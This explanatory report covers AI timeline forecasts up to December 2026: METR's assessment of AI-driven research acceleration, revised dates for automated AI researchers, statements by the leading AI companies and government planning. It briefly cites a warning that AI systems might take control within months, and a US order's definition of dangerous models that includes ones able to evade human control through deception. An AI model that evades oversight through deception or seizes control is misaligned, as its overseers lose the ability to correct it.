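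METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlighted another finding, that no obvious bottleneck would stop further acceleration over the next year.

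Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted most of the key evidence because the details could speed up other developers. It also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Chan and Huamani (2026) noted in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares. They added that METR relies on donations and charges no fee for such work, though companies give it free use of their models. Anthropic could have wanted to look fast, but METR used its right to disclose that the redactions had affected its findings.

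### Why the forecasts had to move

If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of that rise, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. Lifland and colleagues adopted that figure and compared it with their August forecasts. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

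The speed-up and the arrival date are linked, because the simulated futures in which AI was already accelerating research this much in 2026 are the ones in which it takes over research soon. The group kept only the futures that matched METR's estimate. In these the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. It also tried several simpler methods:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
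|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only futures with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI can automate | late 2027 |
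| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid 2028 |

All the forecasters came to think that this milestone would probably arrive in 2027. That shortened Kokotajlo's expected wait by nearly half or more. Lifland's forecast must have moved further, since in August he had not expected even an Automated Coder until 2030. They gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, which would beat top experts at virtually everything, would arrive before 2028. These dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

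How far a reader should follow the forecasters depends on how strong METR's evidence is. A reader might start with a 4% chance that the speed-up is at least 1.7, and think METR would be ten times as likely to publish this estimate if that were true as if it were false. The odds then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a 29% chance. If METR would be thirty times as likely to publish it, the chance is 56%. The initial 4% could also have been too low because the model was wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for an error but reached no firm conclusion.

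Other prominent people revised in the same two weeks. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI systems might take control within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She reasoned that doubling overall progress demands much more than doubling researchers' speed:

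1. Progress comes from training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty in METR's estimate, she used 2 to 3.
2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
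3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about 12. Cotra stressed that her figure was very uncertain, but its match with the staff's figure gives some support to reports that many forecasters had dismissed.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

Her calculation holds computing power for experiments to its old growth. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy more of it. He used a rule in which progress is proportional to

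labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If labour and computing power grow in proportion, labour contributes 55% of the combined effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also put AI's own share below half. This makes a runaway acceleration less certain, because a company can add copies of an AI model much faster than it can build data centres.

An industry-wide trend can also change because a different company has taken the lead. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd described this pattern in revenue during spring 2026. Leading companies' combined revenue was growing faster each year, largely because Anthropic, whose revenue was growing tenfold annually, made up more of the total. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied similar reasoning to capabilities in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed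 in 2024, when it began training reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If Anthropic had simply adopted the same kind of training later, its speed-up would be a single increase that would not necessarily be followed by another.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph as a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. METR had rejected the idea of a jump alone, but not this combination.

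These accounts fit the public data about as well as METR's does, and the lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers favours nostalgebraist's account. But when METR's researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI, they had seen further evidence that the critics had not. The public graph alone would not justify moving a median forecast to 2027.

### Late corrections and possible overreaction

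*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that METR's finding should have surprised nobody. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Mowshowitz pointed out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x for the year. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his own expectations because he had already made the major ones.

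There had been earlier signs too. In July Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He found that AI had more than doubled each researcher's output if the code was as good as before, though some of his colleagues disagreed. In August Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the factor just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). After reading that version, METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold.

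Forecasters had reasons to discount what Anthropic's staff said. METR's experiment in early 2025 found that developers took 19% longer with AI tools, and people in such studies tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. When Anthropic reported a median twofold speed-up among its heaviest users in November 2025, a participant in a forum thread on wunan's page replied, "I basically just don't believe it." A newer experiment by METR (2026) found some speed-up, but METR considered it very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no".

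The discount made a large difference to the dates. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold coding speed-up, and the AI Futures Project derived a doubling time of 3.5 months from the staff surveys. With those two figures, the simple formula puts the Automated Coder at around the start of 2027. Kokotajlo's more cautious inputs gave May 2028. His caution was reasonable in spring, when the surveys were almost the only evidence. It was harder to defend by the end of September, and Mowshowitz's complaint is fair for those who had not revised their timelines by then.

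Mowshowitz also worries that some people now go too far by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 slightly below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%, but he and the project disagree more about how firmly to plan on the odds than about the odds themselves.

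Naam (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Extending METR's trend to September 2026 gives a task horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, but internal data from OpenAI and Google imply horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes, respectively, on the companies' real research work. Naam had no comparable figures for Anthropic, which may be well ahead, and some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a good reason not to treat benchmark horizons as a measure of ordinary work. The gap is weaker evidence against forecasts based on coding speed-up, which the AI Futures Project already preferred by August.

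The most important doubt about the 2027 dates is whether AI's judgement is good enough. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of public models. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet in the median simulated future behind the February 2027 date, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. Anthropic's unreleased models may have better judgement than the public ones, but outsiders have not seen the evidence that could settle this.

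## What did the AI companies say, and when did it change?

Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind began to say publicly that AI might match or surpass human experts within about a decade, and later within a few years. Among researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was still 2047. Since 2025, the companies have hardly moved their dates earlier, while outside forecasters have. OpenAI has kept a target for 2028, Anthropic's earliest date has slipped from 2026 to 2027, and Google DeepMind's best-known leaders have stayed near 2028 or 2030.

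Some of these statements deserve more weight than others. Several colleagues and perhaps a lawyer usually review a company document, such as a submission to a government, so its wording is deliberate. An executive's essay is also carefully worded, but it gives one person's view, and a number from an interview may change from one month to the next. Few of the statements include a probability, so their meaning depends heavily on words such as "could", "plausible" and "expect", which reporters often drop.

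### OpenAI from 2021 to 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* that programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, and work on assembly lines within ten. He expected them to do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries, only in the decades after that.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it, so its staff had a long head start. In its February 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the company did not yet give a date for AGI, which it described as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It wrote that AGI could come soon or far in the future.

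The first dates came from OpenAI in May 2023, two months after it released GPT-4. In *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman and two of his co-founders called it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In July, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* that superintelligence, a much higher level of capability than AGI, could arrive "this decade". It gave a new team four years to work out how to control such systems and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far.

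OpenAI responded about nine months after GPT-4 finished training. These statements were clearly more ambitious than Altman's 2021 essay, but they don't show how far OpenAI's expected dates moved, because "conceivable" and "could" are compatible with a 10% chance and the 2021 essay gave only a rough order of events.

Altman's September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, gave an even vaguer timeline. He wrote that superintelligence was possible within "a few thousand days", though it might take longer. Two thousand days after publication is March 2030, and five thousand is June 2038. Only the shortest reading comes close to the 2023 timeline of "this decade". OpenAI had released o1 eleven days before the essay, so a major capability jump did not lead him to state an earlier date.

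Altman was more confident in his next essay, *Reflections* (January 2025), but gave no date for AGI. He wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In a Bloomberg interview published at about the same time, he said AGI would probably arrive during the new president's term, which ends in January 2029. "Probably" implies more than 50%, so this remark is closer to a median date than anything in the company's documents. He also wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI was beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence, so he may have had a fairly modest kind of AGI in mind.

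### The September 2026 target

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI replaced these loose statements with two dated targets for automating its own research. In a livestream that day, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (quoted in Ammon News, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, 2026). He also wrote on X that the company might totally fail to meet these targets.

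Reports of the event were less cautious. The Information described the dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The headline of *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* used "will" instead of "plausible". Harvey (2025) explained in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the system in the second target would handle whole research projects by itself instead of only answering questions.

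OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target, an AI research intern. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) defines this as a system that handles clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. Altman repeated the claim on stage three weeks later (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

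The company published several measurements of how its researchers use agents:

- In mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been below that of the human staff.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the start of the year the median researcher had used agents only modestly.
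- Success rates generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks.
- People had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.
- High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

The first two figures measure effort and spending, not results. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all night on a failed experiment raises the figure as much as one that succeeds. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI was assessing its own work, since it chose both the target and the test.

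That objection is fair about the process, because "intern-level" in Altman's announcement was vague enough to allow an easy test. But the definition OpenAI used isn't trivial, and the target was very probably met. An intern works under direction, so frequent human help is compatible with success. The open mathematical problems that OpenAI's unreleased model solved a month later also support the claim. They were well-defined research tasks, and skilled people had spent much longer than a few days on many of them without success. But they were not AI research, where choosing a good question matters more.

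OpenAI kept the second date, March 2028. The time remaining fell from 29 months to 18 only because eleven months had passed. Fortune (2026) describes the system due that month as one that could set its own research questions. By November the outside forecasters at the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a milestone at least as demanding, in 2027, so their forecast had become earlier than OpenAI's.

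However, a median forecast has an even chance of being too early, while managers usually set a deadline they think they can meet. Someone who gives a 50% chance by mid-2027 and a 75% chance by March 2028 could sensibly announce the later date. OpenAI may therefore have privately come to expect an earlier date during 2026 without changing its target.

### Anthropic's dates

Anthropic published its first general statement on timelines, *Core Views on AI Safety*, in March 2023. It discussed timelines again in a statement after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and a month later in a submission to the White House, which had asked for advice on its AI plan. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written two long essays under his own name, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), and given many interviews.

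| Date | Kind of statement | Milestone | Stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Company document | Broadly human-level AI | More than a 10% chance within ten years |
| August 2023 | Interview | AI that seems like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | Possibly in two or three years |
| October 2024 | Executive's essay | "Powerful AI" | As early as 2026, or possibly much later |
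| February 2025 | Company document | A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
| March 2025 | Company document | Powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 |
| January 2026 | Executive's essay | Powerful AI | As little as one to two years away, or considerably longer |

Amodei defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The "country of geniuses" is a very large number of copies of such a system working at once.

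In March 2023, the probability Anthropic gave for reaching an AI milestone by 2033 might have been as low as 11%. In March 2025, the company told a government that it expected a more demanding milestone by early 2027. Amodei's August 2023 interview suggests that he personally had short timelines well before the company put them into a formal document. Kokotajlo, too, had short timelines long before he described them in detail in his scenario.

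Critics have accused Amodei of always placing AGI two or three years away. They argue that he gave that range in August 2023 and was still giving about the same range in early 2025. Technology executives have a poor record with such forecasts. From 2015 onwards, Elon Musk said nearly every year that fully self-driving Teslas were about a year away.

Amodei's two remarks describe different milestones. His 2023 remark was about a system that could talk like an educated person for an hour, which chatbots could arguably do by 2026, as he had suggested. A system can do that without being able to do original science, the milestone in his other remark. Treating the two as forecasts of the same event unfairly makes his timeline look as if it had slipped by a year and a half.

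His dates for powerful AI did move later. In October 2024 the earliest date he considered possible was 2026, a little over a year away. In January 2026 it was January 2027, exactly a year away. FutureSearch also charted his median moving later during 2025.

Some of that movement was unavoidable, because the early end of any forecast has to move later once a date such as January 2026 passes without the event. The later end is more informative, but Amodei committed to little there, since both essays allow for a much longer wait. The White House submission is therefore the most useful of Anthropic's statements, because it gives a window and uses the word "expect", so readers will soon be able to check it.

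In early December 2026 that window is still open. In November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Anthropic's internal Claude models. The proof surely counts as the work of a prizewinner, but Anthropic promised ability across most disciplines and long stretches of independent work. METR's finding about the limits of AI's independent work on model training suggests that the company's internal models had not yet reached that level.

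### Google DeepMind's dates

Google DeepMind's main document on the subject is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025. The paper covers systems up to "Exceptional AGI", meaning AI that performs as well as the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was one of the writers.

Google DeepMind's 145-page safety report anticipated an Exceptional AGI "before the end of the current decade", according to *Google DeepMind Predicts AGI by 2030, Details Safety Plans in 145-Page Report*. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, used the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030". The report is more cautious where it discusses timelines directly, saying that they are highly uncertain and that it is "plausible" that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. Calling 2030 plausible does not mean that DeepMind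 considers it the most likely date, and the report argues for preparing early either way.

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and longtime chief executive, has given his dates mostly in interviews. In May 2023 he thought AGI could be just a few years away, or perhaps within a decade. In January 2025 he put it three to five years away, but that March he told reporters that many of the necessary abilities would emerge over the next five to ten years. The middle of his range moved from early 2029 to late 2032 in two months, with no bad news about AI that could explain the change. This shift was larger than the one that led newspapers to report that the AI Futures Project had pushed back its dates.

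Interviewers had asked Hassabis about slightly different things, and he was presumably giving round numbers from memory. His other remarks cluster around 2030. In June 2025 he said that AGI would allow people to colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030" (Wilkins, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*). At the World Economic Forum in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade and said that his view had not changed in the past year. His forecast is best treated as fixed at about 2030, with an error of a few years on any single remark.

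Legg's estimate has stayed fixed for much longer. At the end of 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast for human-level AGI unchanged for another year. It was a log-normal distribution (a curve with a long right-hand tail) with its mean at 2028 and its peak at 2025. In a podcast interview in October 2023 he gave a 50% chance by 2028. He gave the same answer in December 2025 for "minimal AGI", meaning AI that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do.

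A mean is not a median, but for a log-normal curve one can be worked out from the other figures:

median = mean^(2/3) × peak^(1/3).

At the end of 2011, the mean of Legg's forecast was 16 years away and the peak 13, which puts the median 14.9 years away, in late 2026. His median therefore moved later by a year or two over fourteen years, or perhaps not at all, since he may have been repeating a round figure.

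By keeping his median at 2028, Legg implicitly treated the news between 2011 and 2025 as good enough to bring AGI forward by about two years. His 2011 curve gave a 43% chance that AGI would exist by the end of 2025. If he had learned since then only that it had not arrived, rescaling the rest of the curve would have moved his median to about the middle of 2030. Part of the difference may be due to a change of milestone, though, because "minimal" AGI sounds easier than the human-level AGI of 2011.

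Legg's estimate shows that keeping a date can be a better response than making a large revision. He started with an early date and had little to correct, while the surveyed researchers stayed near 2060 until 2022 and then had to move by 13 years. But we don't yet know whether 2028 is right, and many other people's early forecasts have already failed, so his consistency alone is weak evidence of foresight.

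None of the company's more recent statements gives a new date. In September 2026, Legg, Hassabis and the senior Google executive James Manyika used the phrase "As we near AGI" to introduce the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on the effects of AGI.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts of its own progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. Decrypt, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

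The second came from Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom Google had appointed to lead DeepMind in August, according to 羅's *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (2026). The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in a *Financial Times* interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. He was explaining why the company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

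The two statements can both be true because their terms mean different things. "End-to-end" acceleration means faster progress across the whole process, from the first idea to the finished model. Kavukcuoglu used "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that helps people design, train and debug its successors. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not say the process runs on its own.

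AI help can greatly speed up one part of model development while speeding up the whole process much less. Suppose that writing and debugging code takes 30% of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes that part three times as fast. Total time falls by 20%, so development is only 1.25 times as fast. An engineer would call the help a major factor, even though an evaluator looking for a doubling in development speed would report no significant acceleration.

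Some real change may also have occurred between the two dates. Google wrote the October report for Argon, the first of the four models, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the release of the fourth. But six weeks is a short time for a lab's whole way of working to change, and the setting probably matters more. A finding of strong acceleration in a safety report could oblige the company to add costly precautions, whereas an executive giving a newspaper interview about a successful series of products has good reason to stress momentum.

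羅 reports that Kavukcuoglu still described being first to AGI as a long-term goal, which fits poorly with his colleagues' phrase "As we near AGI" from two months earlier. Neither statement amounts to a revised timeline, and outsiders have no firm evidence of whether Google has moved its date since Hassabis's remark in January 2026.

### Inside knowledge

Company leaders see new models before anyone else, which is the best reason to take their timelines seriously. In early 2025, 80,000 Hours said these leaders had the best view of the next generation of systems and had been among the most accurate about recent progress. It also said they had been too optimistic in the past, and it expected progress to be slower than they predicted, though maybe by only a few years.

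But OpenAI had GPT-4 only seven months before the public did. A lead that short is very useful for forecasting the next year but much less useful for forecasting 2030, because OpenAI hasn't built the systems that will determine the outcome by then either. This is a reason to trust its eleven-month target for an AI research intern more than its remarks about superintelligence within a decade.

Even with inside knowledge of its own research, OpenAI underestimated a single year of AI progress, at least in mathematics. In *AI progress and recommendations*, a November 2025 post, it wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Eleven months later, its own model had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, about two years ahead of its forecast for significant discoveries.

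That error is also some evidence against the view that company forecasts are pure advertising. A firm that only wanted to impress investors would be unlikely to predict less than it achieved. It might have made modest predictions in order to beat them, but that doesn't fit well with its willingness to talk about superintelligence.

### Incentives and selection

Still, there are good reasons to suspect the companies of advertising. A company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire more easily, and may get more attention from governments. OpenAI announced its two research targets on the day it completed a restructuring. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* notes that the restructuring opened up new ways to raise capital. Anthropic made its autumn 2026 statements while it was preparing to sell shares.

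These motives can better explain why company dates are early than why they changed. OpenAI already needed capital in March 2021, two years after Microsoft had invested a billion dollars in it, but Altman still placed general scientific ability decades away. The need for money has grown enormously since, so incentives may explain part of the shift. They cannot easily explain why Amodei pushed his dates back during 2025, when Anthropic was raising more money than ever.

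Clark is puzzled that warnings from AI companies do not attract more attention, and acknowledges that some people regard them as "a form of galaxy brained marketing". The DeepMind paper he was discussing warns of severe harm from the product, which would be a strange way to sell it. But a warning that a technology could be dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and investors may pay more attention to the power than to the danger.

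Some critics judge the companies' timelines by the revenue they projected to investors. According to press reports in 2025, Anthropic expected revenue of about $34.5 billion in 2027, and OpenAI expected $100–120 billion in 2029. Microsoft's annual revenue at the time was about $250 billion, so the projections seem low for companies that expected to own a "country of geniuses", though they were high for young companies. The better reply to these critics is that a new technology takes years to spread and competition keeps prices down. A weaker reply is that investors would not have believed higher figures, which conveniently assumes that the companies were sincere in public and understated their hopes in private. The projections also proved too cautious. Anthropic could have reached its figure if its revenue had grown two- to fourfold a year, and by spring 2026 it was growing tenfold a year.

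Selection probably explains these leaders' short timelines at least as much as money does. Legg reached his estimate before DeepMind had a product to sell or Google to answer to, so he did not adopt it to please investors. He helped found a company to build AGI partly because he thought AGI was feasible in his lifetime, while people who expected it in 2100 went into other work. This is a better reason to think the leaders are sincere than to think they are right. Their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei worked at OpenAI before he founded Anthropic, and the leaders of all three companies have read the same arguments about scaling and followed one another's results for a decade.

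For an outsider, statements that go against a company's interest deserve the most weight. OpenAI gained nothing by publishing that people had to step in during most of its agents' successful day-long tasks, and that figure is better evidence of how near an automated researcher is than the word "plausible". Statements that name an ability and a date within about two years deserve the next most weight, because the company has some inside knowledge over that period and will have to face the result. Remarks about AGI in five or ten years deserve much less, and changes in them between interviews deserve almost none.

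## When did governments start to plan for earlier dates?

Governments began to plan for much more capable AI in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Before then, most national strategies left out human-level AI or described it as remote. Very few governments have given a date, because their strategies are mainly about investment, skills and regulation. Readers therefore have to infer a government's timeline from how it describes future AI.

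A four-step scale makes these descriptions easier to compare. It covers AI that could match people across most mental work, and AI capable enough to threaten national security:

- Absent: the government does not mention such AI.
- Distant: the government mentions it as a long-term matter, with no date.
- Near-term: the government prepares for it as something that could exist within about ten years.
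- Dated: the government names a year, or a range of years, in which it expects such AI.

The scale is coarse, so a government whose officials privately moved their expected date from 2060 to 2045 would probably stay at "distant". It also matters whose opinion a document contains, because a government commits itself to much less by reporting that some experts expect AGI soon than by saying so itself.

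### The United Kingdom

In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, the UK government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning AGI whose aims differ from those of its makers. It gave no date, so the strategy counts as "distant". GPT-3 had already been out for more than a year. The government also promised "a more precise and timely approach to monitoring progress on AI", so it seems to have known that it could not follow the field well.

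Two years later, the UK government's position had changed. On 26 October 2023, the week before an international AI summit at Bletchley Park, the government released two papers on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable general-purpose models. Its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* announced them the day Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave a speech.

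UK government officials started the research for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* in April 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release. They drew on more than 50 experts, whose estimates of when AGI would first arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several experts at the leading companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The officials then wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 so that ministers could test policies against different futures.

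The other paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, came closest to admitting surprise, stating that the abilities of these models "have appeared faster than we expected". It reported that leading companies thought they might, within the decade, build AI better than human experts at most economically valuable work. It also reported that many researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match people's general abilities within twenty years.

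Both papers only just qualify as "near-term". The government stated in each that it was not setting out policy, and the dates came from other people. In Annex A, officials doubted that AGI was a useful concept, because a model could be dangerous without matching humans at everything. They also warned that companies' need for investment was highly likely to influence what company leaders said about progress.

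The government's evidence was already becoming outdated when it was published. Officials wrote that in some surveys the median researcher gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance by 2035. In the AI Impacts survey that had closed two days earlier, but whose results were still unpublished, the chance reached 10% by 2027. In the 2022 round it had reached 10% by 2029, so "by 2035" was a cautious summary of what researchers already thought.

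The UK government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 was mainly about economic growth. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote it, thought it very likely that AI systems would soon be able to plan and act towards a goal. He recommended expanding public computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, but gave no date for AGI. The plan also counts as "near-term", though it emphasises AI's benefits rather than its dangers.

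The strongest British statement came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 called it "plausible" that progress "in the coming years" would lead to abilities widely acknowledged as AGI. In 2023 officials had mostly reported what outside experts believed, but this was AISI's own judgement, based on two years of testing more than 30 models. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 5% of AISI's software tasks that take an expert at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed more than 40%.

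AISI warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast, and "the coming years" could mean three years or fifteen. It had also begun to study what might delay AI that could automate most cognitive labour. *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, published in autumn 2025, draws on AISI staff's interviews with experts about the remaining barriers.

### AISI's revision of its own trend

AISI has published a numerical revision to one of its estimates, which governments rarely do. It estimates models' time horizons on cybersecurity tasks, as METR does for software. In November 2025, it estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, a change it published in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that May. By then, two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had exceeded both trends.

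The revision makes a large difference to any date based on the trend. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. A 40-hour working week is 150 times as long, or about 7.2 doublings:

7.2 × 8 months ≈ 58 months, or mid-2030

7.2 × 4.7 months ≈ 34 months, or mid-2028.

Three months of new results and analysis therefore moved the implied date two years earlier. AISI did not make this calculation, and it said its curve was neither a prediction nor a law. Part of the change may come from the different periods measured. AISI measured the faster rate only from late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, while the data in its Trends Report went back to early 2023.

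The faster rate held when any single model released before Mythos Preview was left out, with doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's software results implied 4.2 months. But the test had too few hard tasks to measure the newest models well. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them. AISI also limited how much text a model could process per task to keep the results comparable, which made the models look weaker than they were.

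The institute published the new estimate without waiting for another annual report. By late October 2026, AISI's list of publications included dozens of shorter posts but no second Trends Report.

### The United States

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt led, published its final report in March 2021. It wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, but that date was for using AI that already existed or soon would. On more general AI, the commissioners wrote that advances could bring sudden leaps in ability, and they recommended watching for them. Their report belongs in the "distant" category.

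President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 counts as "near-term". It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that could help people make biological weapons and models that could evade human control through deception. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Developers were increasing training compute about fourfold a year, which would produce a fivefold increase in about fourteen months. Officials were evidently preparing for the next generation of models, though they gave no date for AGI.

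In Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, another "near-term" document, officials explained their expectation more fully than in the executive order. They wrote that the forces behind recent progress, such as better algorithms and heavier investment, showed little sign of weakening, and that AI might continue to become more powerful and more general. They told agencies to test new models for dangerous abilities and to adopt AI faster.

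President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is mostly about winning a technological race with China through less regulation and faster construction of data centres. It also expects the most powerful systems to pose new national security risks in the near future, including cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, but gives no more specific date.

As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow. Such powers make sense only if legislators think that models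 worth blocking could arrive soon, so the proposals count as "near-term" even though they give no date.

### Changes of government

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The order included a reporting rule for powerful models, which the new administration removed because it saw the rule as a burden on American companies. The evidence at the time gave no reason to drop the rule, since it pointed towards faster progress. OpenAI had announced o3 a month before, and between late December and late February, forecasters on Metaculus moved their median date for strong AGI 21 months earlier.

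The change of administration affected what the government wanted to do about powerful AI much more than what it expected AI to become. Officials under both Biden and Trump described serious risks from the next few generations of models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety", but the centre still tests models. In summer 2026, for example, it assessed a Chinese model's hacking ability jointly with the UK's AISI.

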